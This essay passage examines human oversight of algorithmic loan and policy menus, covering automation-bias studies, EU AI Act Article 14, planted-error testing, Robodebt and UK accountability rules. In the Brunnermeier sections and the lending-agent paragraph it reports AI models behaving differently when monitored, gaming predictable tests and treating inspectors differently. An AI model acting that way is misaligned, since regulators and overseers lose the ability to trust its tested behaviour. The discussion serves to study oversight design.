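Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and both analyses rely on whichever tasks researchers happened to study. The 2026 figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage by hand. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so it can include little evidence on the newest models. Still, the broad result has held as experiments moved from older software to generative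 AI.

The two analyses had different results on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more when they had one, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Neither analysis directly addresses the question about loan D, because the experiments weren't designed to test whether people choosing from a fixed list notice that an item is missing.

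### Reviewers who see the fault and follow the advice anyway

Some reviewers have all the information they need and still don't act on it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who performed well.

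One group chose alone. Another got advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed the two systems equally often.

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the third group had been warned. The discriminatory system was also more accurate in the researchers' own checks, at about 92% against 85% for loans, so following it may have paid better. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An adviser whose bonus depends on profit has a similar reason not to mention loan D.

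Overrides can introduce faults as well as remove them. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, and both Italians and Germans preferred applicants from their own country. People may also follow advice selectively. Participants asked to judge teachers tended to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the hiring and lending experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

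### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than a person's presence. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
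- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the systems listed in Annex III, the duties in both articles are among those postponed to December 2027.

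*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Someone overseeing a hiring system would have to consider EU non-discrimination law, even if the system met its provider's statistical measure of fairness. It can then be hard to tell whether the software has unduly influenced her decision, because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with.

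An overseer can reject a menu because the article lets her disregard an output, but it doesn't mention letting her see the options that the system removed. She could argue that nobody can interpret a menu correctly without knowing what it leaves out. That seems a reasonable reading of the article, though no court has tested it. The article also sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. Asking them to stay aware of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

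In the branch customer's case, the act, like the Consumer Credit Directive, would probably cover the risk filter but not the ranking.

### Design measures and what they cost

Before the menu appears, the adviser could write down what he would look for, such as "fixed rate, three years, lowest total cost". Green cites research in which people worked better with an algorithm after making their own preliminary decision. If the software compares the note with the full product list, it will also find D, a match that the menu lacks. Writing the note takes a minute or two per customer, and some advisers will cling to their first idea. It also depends on skills that the menu may weaken. De-Arteaga and her co-authors wondered whether hotline workers who had never done the job without the score would catch its errors as well as those who had.

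**"None of these" and "show me more".** One click on "show me more" would have revealed loan D, because it was next in the ranking. It wouldn't have revealed the eight loans that the rules and the risk filter had removed, unless the designers listed those too, with the reasons. "None of these" has to connect the customer to someone who can offer something else. If it only ends the session, the customer still has to take the offer or leave with nothing. These buttons reduce accuracy when the menu is very good, as in the image experiment where people did worse once they could choose outside the list. The lender should record what people choose after pressing them and check whether they ended up better off.

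Accepting and rejecting should also take similar effort, which is reportedly not the case in the Home Office tool.

A chooser can check one menu against a rival menu. The lender could rank the same loans by cost to the borrower and show the adviser both lists, or at least tell him when they differ. A minister could ask a second team for options before it sees the first team's paper. The rival menu needs a different source or goal. Two rankings of the same 12 products will both miss the credit union's cheaper loan, and two language models may also omit the same options. A second menu also costs money to produce and gives the chooser more to read.

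The adviser could write one sentence, in their own words, on why the recommended loan suits this customer better than the next best one. De-Arteaga and her co-authors mention earlier research in which people relied less on automation when they had to answer for their decisions. But advisers will soon paste in the same sentence each time, so a manager has to read a sample of the reasons. Some US agencies already require written reasons for overrides, and Green lists this requirement among the practices that still need evaluation.

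People need enough time to check the options. In February 2025, VA officials had under 11 hours for 1,049 contract actions, or less than 38 seconds each if one person read them all. Time pressure and complicated tasks both seem to make people rely more on software. Giving people more time is also the most expensive measure. Five extra minutes on each of 200 menus a day adds almost 17 hours of daily work, enough for about two more employees.

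A lender could spend those hours more selectively. If its two rankings disagree on 30 of the 200 menus, reviewing each of those for half an hour takes 15 hours. The other 170 would then get very little attention, so reviewers should also examine a few of them at random, in case both rankings share a fault.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they divided the work than when both did the same task, although this too is only a correlation. In the branch, the adviser could find out what the customer needs and which terms she can't accept, and the software could then search all 12 products for loans that fit. He would contribute what he knows instead of checking a calculation he can't see.

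### Planting faulty menus

An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch faults by planting some. In an invented example, a lender mixes 20 flawed menus into a batch of 200, and its reviewers catch 6, or 30%. With so few flawed menus, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 54%. The check is weak, because even at the top of that range reviewers would miss almost half of the faults, but the lender can't tell whether they catch closer to one fault in eight or one in two. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either way would take around 80 flawed menus.

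The lender should also count how many of the 180 sound menus the reviewers rejected, because someone who rejects everything would catch all 20 faults. If the reviewers rejected 9 sound menus, or 5%, they can tell good menus from bad ones to some extent. If they had rejected 54, or 30%, they would have done no better than guessing.

Which faults the reviewers catch matters at least as much as how many. Suppose that ten of the planted menus had a visible fault, such as a wrong interest rate, and the other ten lacked the cheapest loan for which the customer qualified. Suppose also that all six catches were visible faults, so the reviewers missed every omission. If both kinds of fault were equally easy to catch, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The true catch rate for omissions could still be as high as 31%, but the lender would have good reason to stop relying on reviewers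 to find missing loans. It could then give reviewers the full product list and repeat the test to see whether they catch more omissions.

Several details can spoil the result:

- The planted faults should copy ones that have really occurred, because absurd menus are too easy to spot.
- Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which menus are planted.
- Someone has to intercept every planted menu before a customer can accept anything on it.
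- If only four reviewers share the 200 menus, the real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, for the same reason as in a trial with only a few caseworkers.
- A catch counts only if the menu then gets corrected, so the lender should follow each report to its end.

One flawed menu in ten is probably more than reviewers see in ordinary work, and they may be less alert when flaws are rare, so the test could overstate how well they usually catch them. A prime minister's office can't plant errors in advice about a real crisis, but it can plant them in crisis exercises.

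Green wants agencies to run experiments before they adopt a system, first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will use it. Ideally, the experiments would compare people alone, the system alone and both together, as those in the 2024 analysis did. If the system alone does best, the agency may still want a person involved, perhaps because the law requires it or the test can't measure everything that matters. But it should stop claiming that the person makes the decisions more accurate.

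### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Organisations often don't run such tests, and instead report how often staff reject what the system proposes. European data-protection regulators have suggested that a reviewer who almost always agrees with a system isn't really reviewing it, while a menu-setter could present the same figure as proof that its menus are good. The figure can't settle the argument, because very different offices can produce it:

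| | Flawed menus | Flawed menus caught | Sound menus rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Office 2 | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Office 3 | 0% | None to catch | 5% | 5% |

Reviewers in the first office make no mistakes. Reviewers in the second reject menus at random, and 38% of all customers receive a flawed menu. In the third, every override is a mistake. A high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one, as in the case of the US judges who overrode recommendations to release people.

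The override rate becomes informative when combined with a planted-error test. If *p* is the share of menus that are flawed, *c* the share of flawed menus that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound menus they reject, then

override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f, so p = (override rate − f) / (c − f).

Suppose the lender's reviewers reject 6% of menus in ordinary work. If *c* is 30% and *f* is 5%, about 4% of the menus are flawed. Out of 10,000 menus, 400 would be flawed, and the reviewers would catch 120 and miss 280. They would also reject 480 sound menus, so only one rejection in five would be justified. These numbers are rough because the test's estimate of *c* is so uncertain. About 14% of menus would be flawed if *c* were 12%, but only 2% if it were 54%. The uncertainty in *f* widens the range further.

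Reviewers' habits also change. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2018 study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A lender that tests its reviewers in the month it installs the software would need to retest them a year later and whenever the menu changes enough that they have to look for different faults.

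## Deciding who answers when nobody can explain the options

Even a well-tested human check misses some bad menus, and somebody then has to answer for them. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control what it did. This standard covers the maker of a faulty drill and a user who ignores the manual. But some machines keep changing their own rules as they learn, partly by making mistakes, so neither the maker nor the user can foresee what they will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility leave no one responsible for some harm.

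At the hypothetical lender, this gap could apply at most to the vendor's models of default and acceptance. The lender's own staff decided to multiply acceptance by profit and to show three loans, and they could easily have predicted the effects.

Someone also tends to get blamed, fairly or not. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" because that person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open but a control room light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it, yet the operators who believed the light still took much of the blame.

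Elish studied a handful of accidents, which can't show how often this happens. But the branch adviser is in a similar position. He is the person an angry customer can find, but he had no say in the formula or the cut-off. A lender that promises "a person makes the final decision" may be choosing in advance who will take the blame.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. Its method was easy to explain. Australian benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

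In an invented example, a woman receives benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the scheme calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each fortnight on benefits and bills her A$5,200. She owes nothing, but to prove it she might have to find payslips from years earlier, because the scheme had removed most of the checks that staff used to make with employers.

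In 2021 the Federal Court said the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said it needed none. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the law no longer needed to change. Morrison rejected the finding. If she was right, Cabinet chose an option without being told of a legal problem that should have ruled it out.

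Throughout the scheme, there were forums that could question the department. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, but the department didn't appeal and kept sending similar demands to other people. Individual complainants could therefore win their cases without making anyone answer for the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote that the method was probably unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

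The consequences came slowly. The government conceded one test case in November 2019, began refunds in 2020 and agreed to a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could penalise only those still in the service. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

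Holmes also recommended that agencies explain their automated systems in plain language and let independent experts examine the underlying rules. Both would help, but neither addresses the main failure, because officials had understood the method and its legal problem from the start. Before accepting that a menu is too complex for anyone to answer for, an investigator should check whether anyone with authority has been held accountable for the simple parts.

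### Why people could trust aspirin before they understood it

Suppose that the simple parts are in order and one part really is beyond explanation. Brunnermeier, in the August 2026 paper that introduced the term "asymmetric understanding", starts by asking what it would take to understand such a system. His answer is that understanding is always relative to a question. The question specifies what someone wants to know, which changes the answer has to survive, and how much error is acceptable. A person's model of the world, M, counts as understanding if

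‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every change *i* that the question covers and every correct but more detailed model M′. Here *a* is the answer, and ε is the acceptable error. In words, a deeper account would not change the answer by enough to matter.

For example, a lender predicts that 4% of next year's borrowers will default, and it can tolerate an error of half a percentage point if interest rates stay within two points of today's. It understands the default rate under those conditions if no correct, more detailed account of its borrowers would move the prediction outside 3.5% to 4.5%. It might still have no idea what would happen if unemployment doubled. The lender can never prove that it understands, because someone might always find a better model that gives a different answer.

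Aspirin is Brunnermeier's example of something people could use safely without knowing how it worked. It went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain its mechanism until 1971, and his explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. Trials and experience had been enough because society had institutions that people trusted to check the evidence, and because aspirin "does not adapt, strategize, or fabricate evidence about itself".

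Aspirin's history is a little less reassuring than this suggests. In the 1980s health authorities began warning parents not to give aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox, because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Eight decades of use had shown that aspirin relieves pain, but not whether it was safe for those children. That fits Brunnermeier's definition, and it is a warning for anyone who wants to trust a menu because it has "worked" for years but doesn't specify what it has done well.

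Understanding is asymmetric when one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other side's best account of the first is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier illustrates this with the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it helped win the game. The asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out the move's logic. Two trading programs that cannot predict each other do not meet the definition, because it requires one side to be able to predict the other.

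Loan D doesn't meet it either. The customer lacked a fact that the lender could have told her in one sentence. Economists call this asymmetric information, and disclosure would fix it. Disclosure helps much less when nobody can translate the system's rule into terms that people use.

A system that adapts can also undermine the kind of testing that made aspirin trustworthy. Brunnermeier suggests that trading software could learn which transactions attract a regulator's attention and which tests are predictable. He cites experiments in which some AI models changed their behaviour when they detected signs of monitoring. Researchers designed those experiments to provoke such behaviour, and he acknowledges that the results do not show how common it is in ordinary use. The problem doesn't require advanced AI. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests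 and reduced pollution only during them.

Brunnermeier presents the paper as a working outline about an extreme scenario, and he thinks AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh the risks. Nobody has yet measured the gap in understanding that worries him. His distinction is still useful because it separates systems that people can judge by their results from those whose results may mislead them.

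### No explanation, no use

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defends a right to explanation in "The Right to Explanation" (2022). She bases it on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to know an institution's rules beforehand so that they can plan, and how the rules were applied afterwards so that they can object to mistakes. An applicant who knows only that a computer refused her can do neither. An institution that takes this right seriously would often have to avoid systems it can't explain, though Vredenburgh's argument doesn't by itself rule out opaque systems.

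Some people may be worse off so that everyone else can have an explanation. Suppose that out of 10,000 creditworthy applicants, an opaque model wrongly refuses 300 and a readable one wrongly refuses 400. Choosing the readable model would deny loans to another 100 people who could have repaid them. Rudin replies that a readable model is often just as accurate, but that does not address cases where it is less accurate.

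A better defence is that explanations let people correct errors. If more than a quarter of the 400 used the reasons they were given to get the decision changed, fewer than 300 would remain wrongly refused, and the readable model would do better overall, assuming nobody can correct a refusal by the opaque model. Fewer than a quarter would probably complain, since most people don't, but a lender can find out by counting successful complaints.

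A menu strengthens Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation, because a customer can't advocate for an option she has never heard of. It also makes the right harder to apply, since the lender may have omitted an option because of its profits rather than her data.

### Proven performance is enough

The ethicist Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like Brunnermeier, he uses aspirin as an example, and he adds lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for decades without knowing exactly why it works. Some treatments with convincing explanations have also turned out to be useless or harmful when tested. London therefore thinks that careful tests of accuracy protect patients better than a demand for explanations does. He would restrict a system to the tasks for which it has passed such tests.

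Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether explanations are needed for the purposes people usually cite for them. Someone worried about discrimination, for instance, can examine the training data and compare results between groups without knowing how the model works. The study of US tax audits found the racial gap in roughly this way.

A performance record is useful only if it measures the right thing, and with menus the wrong measure is often the easiest to collect. The IRS counted an audit as productive even if the taxpayer had just failed to reply. A lender could prove that its menu predicts very well which loans customers will accept, but customers still wouldn't know whether it hides cheaper ones. A good record also doesn't cover the options the menu left out.

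London could answer that these are reasons to test properly. A lender can compare the price of every loan on its list and approve a small random sample of the loans its risk filter would remove. If the filter predicts a 9% chance of default for each of 200 such loans, about 18 should default. If only eight do, the filter is probably too strict.

That reply works for a system whose behaviour stays the same. Brunnermeier describes a trading system trained during decades of falling interest rates, which may learn to hold long-term bonds whatever happens. Its record would look excellent until rates rose, and no test on the old data would reveal the problem. The human body has not changed in any comparable way since people began taking aspirin.

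### A named person answers anyway

Mills and Sætra deny that complexity removes anyone's responsibility. They imagine a restaurant company whose app uses a learning system to show each customer a different menu. Nobody in the company, including the developers, can explain why a customer sees a particular menu. But people wrote the software, decided to use it in that restaurant, set it to maximise long-term profit, chose which parts of the menu it could change, and shaped the data it learned from. If responsibility depends on control, the people who set those limits remain responsible.

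Mills and Sætra also suggest questions that the designers of such systems should ask themselves, such as whether they could predict and explain how a randomly chosen person will be influenced. The restaurant's staff could not. They would be responsible for the menu but unable to explain it, so a customer who asked why she saw it would get an apology or a refund at best.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime applies a similar idea to financial firms. It began with banks in 2016 and has since spread to most regulated firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can penalise her personally, but it must show that she did not take reasonable steps for someone in her position to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the requirement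 before it took effect.

Regulators can hold a manager responsible for technology that the manager didn't build. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customer accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly afterwards. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It faulted him for not doing enough to check that the main supplier was ready, which he could have done without understanding the supplier's code.

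In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, which criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The report asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year, including on who within a firm should answer when AI causes harm. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to a 2024 document that already set out how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers rules apply to AI.

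The FCA had also asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His report, published in July as the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), recommended monitoring the move to autonomous systems and adapting the rules to it. The law firm TLT reports in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* that Mills considered the regime robust while people operate a system or work alongside it, but saw a possible gap in accountability once they only approve or observe what it does. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that no respondent to the review argued for changing the accountability model itself. But Mills left open what "reasonable steps" means for a manager whose systems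 act largely by themselves, as the law firm CMS notes in *The Mills Review*.

In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies in it and stresses that they are illustrative. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* says that the FCA proposed no new rules and expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas. The FCA had found firms that introduced AI tools first and arranged oversight later, which left nobody clearly in charge when problems emerged. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may be unable to explain complex systems in technical detail, but it wants consumers to know what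 part AI plays and what they can do if something goes wrong.

The lawyer David Rundle complained that the FCA's findings reveal little about what it expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). He has a point, because examples of good practice don't show a manager the minimum she must do to avoid a penalty. The first contested case about an AI system will probably make that clearer. Until then, she would be sensible to record what she asked about a system, who answered and which uses she refused to allow.

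Naming a manager as the responsible person can leave her taking the blame for a system she doesn't control. Matthias would object that she still can't foresee what the system will do, and Brunnermeier makes a similar point about rules that require a person to authorise large trades. If nobody can explain the trade, the person approves it blindly, so the rule makes someone liable without giving them control.

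The best reply is that she answers for a decision she did control, which was to put the system into use with certain limits. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot predict when it will bite, but can decide whether to keep it and how strong to make the fence. This justifies making a firm pay for harm even when nobody was careless. It is a weaker reason to punish an individual, and the UK regime reflects this by making her liability depend on whether her own steps were reasonable.

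### Keep some decisions with people

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher of law John Danaher argues that a legitimate public decision requires a process people can follow and take part in, even when software gets good results and someone takes responsibility for it. Software that outperforms people but that they cannot understand could push them out of that process. Danaher considers resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, but doubts that either will fully work without sacrificing other things people value.

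Brunnermeier would keep separate markets for slow human trading and fast AI trading, so that people can continue to trade if the software fails. A switch that turns off all AI trading could cause the crisis it was meant to stop, because the software may account for most of the market's buying and selling. A separate market also helps human traders maintain their skills. He compares the human market to cash, which still worked when a blackout disabled card payments in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

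A fallback costs money every year and may never prove useful. Suppose a lender pays $200,000 a year to keep staff who can put together loan offers by hand. A long software failure would cost the lender $5 million without them and $1 million with them. The fallback pays for itself if the chance of such a failure is above 5% a year. Below that, a competitor that saves the money will usually look better managed until its own software has a long failure. Staff who never use their skills may also have lost them by the time they are needed.

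Firms can reduce that risk by regularly using the fallback on a small share of real cases, which also gives them human decisions to compare with the software's. For public bodies, expected loss in dollars may be the wrong measure, because Danaher's argument would apply even if the software never failed. But he can't show how much worse a decision people should accept so that they can follow it, and nobody else seems to have a convincing answer.

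### Four questions to ask about a menu

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because each works best in different conditions. Someone has to answer for the menu in every case. What else an organisation needs depends on four questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone see soon whether the options were good, including those left out? | A good record can justify a system nobody can explain | Each option needs reasons that people can check without the system |
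| Can someone reverse a mistake at a bearable cost? | Start on a small scale, monitor and repair | Don't let the system narrow the options alone |
| Can the affected person contest the result? | Give her the reasons, and a reviewer who can change it | Appoint someone independent to contest it for her, with access to the logs |
| Will the system behave in use as it did in testing? | Repeat the tests after every change | Limit what it can do and keep people ready to take over |

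The person who answers for a menu should be able to change or withdraw it, which usually rules out the operator. An operator should answer only for what she could have seen and done.

If mistakes are permanent and nobody will find out whether the options were good, an unexplained option should stay off the menu unless every explained one is clearly worse. This rule will sometimes exclude the best option.

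Robodebt is a useful test case for the procedure. It was predictable, so it satisfies the question about testing and would have met any demand for a readable model, but it fails the other questions. The department could count the money it claimed much more easily than the mistakes it made. Refunds couldn't undo the distress, and Holmes heard from the families of people who had killed themselves. Recipients could appeal, but a successful appeal helped only the person who made it. An organisation should therefore also ask whether a successful complaint leads it to look for other people with the same problem.

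Whoever sets the menu will be tempted to answer yes to these questions about it. Departments may face the same temptation in Canada's impact assessments. Someone who gains nothing from the system should answer the questions instead and attach evidence to each yes.

### Applying them to a retail loan menu

The lender can see most results fairly soon. It knows the price of every loan immediately, including those it didn't show, and defaults usually appear within a few years. The random sample of loans that the risk filter would have removed provides much of the missing data on defaults.

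The lender can also fix most mistakes by repaying customers. If its ranking hid loan D from 400 customers, so that each paid $150 more a year, it could move them to D and refund a total of $60,000 for each year they overpaid. A customer who fell behind on a more expensive loan is harder to compensate, because late payments stay on her credit record and may affect what other lenders offer her.

She can't contest the menu now because she doesn't know about D. The lender could fix this by publishing its full list of loans and promising to use its log to explain why any cheaper loan was left off a menu. Most customers will never ask, so someone inside the firm should also check a sample of menus on their behalf.

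An ordinary model of loan default produces the same output whether or not an auditor is testing it, so past tests are a reasonable guide to its behaviour until the model or the economy changes. But the lender's staff could treat obvious test accounts better than real ones, so a regulator should use test customers who look like everyone else.

With those repairs, the lender can use a default model that nobody fully understands, as London would allow. It can't use that excuse for the profit formula or the limit of three loans, which anyone can explain. The executive in charge of consumer lending should answer for the whole menu, because she can change the formula and tell the branches to show a fourth loan. The vendor owes her accurate information about its models, and the contract should require it. The adviser answers for entering the customer's details correctly and for not calling the loans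 "the best" when he can't know that.

The answers change if the lender replaces the list with an AI agent that negotiates with each customer. The agent could learn which customers give in, and could behave differently with those who sound like inspectors. The lender should then restrict the agent to quoting loans and prices from a fixed list, and keep advisers who can make offers without it.

### Applying them to a minister's options in a banking crisis

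Suppose a large bank is running out of money on a Friday evening, and the finance minister must act before markets open on Monday. Software gives her three options, and her officials can't explain why it ranks one of them highest.

She will know within days whether the panic has stopped, but she'll never see what the other options would have done. A sale to a rival bank is almost impossible to undo. Depositors and taxpayers can't object in time, though a parliament can question her later. The software has no track record to judge it by, because major banking crises are rare and differ from each other.

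Brunnermeier imagines financial firms whose AI has learned how authorities react and could arrange the firms' positions so that emergency lending looks unavoidable, even though the real problem is that a bank's debts exceed its assets. Officials might realise this only afterwards. He gives no example of AI doing this, but governments have misread crises without it. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' liabilities overnight, believing the banks were mainly short of cash. Several turned out to have huge losses, and the state eventually put about €64 billion into the banks.

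A little arithmetic shows how sure the minister would need to be. Suppose that an option her officials understand will cost €30 billion. The software's preferred option will cost €10 billion if the software is right and €100 billion if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that it is right, the two have the same expected cost when

10p + 100(1 − p) = 30,

so *p* has to exceed about 78%. Nobody can give her that number honestly.

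The minister can accept a lower *p* if she can stop the option after it starts. If the government could try it for a week and limit the loss to €40 billion, *p* would need to exceed only about 33%. Asking whether the government can do part of it first may help her more than asking the software for a better explanation. Some measures can't be divided this way, since half a guarantee may frighten depositors as much as none.

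The software can therefore add options to her list, but it shouldn't be the only source of them or remove any by itself. A central bank official must be able to defend each option that she can't reverse without mentioning the software. Simple rules fixed in advance, such as lending only against certain kinds of assets, would also leave firms less to exploit. Brunnermeier admits that such blunt rules penalise good risks along with bad ones.

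Much of this has to happen before the crisis. The ministry needs a team that regularly practises writing options without the software, partly because the failing bank may depend on the same AI company. Brunnermeier wants central banks to rehearse the sudden loss of a widely used model, and the ministry could join those rehearsals.

The minister answers to parliament for her choice, and her most senior official answers for how the list was produced. The central bank's governor answers for what he told them about the bank's losses. None of them can answer for the software's reasoning, so the contract should require its supplier to keep the records and appear before a parliamentary committee. If the minister still picks the option that nobody can explain, she should write down before Monday that she knows this, why she thinks the alternatives are worse, and what result would make her stop.
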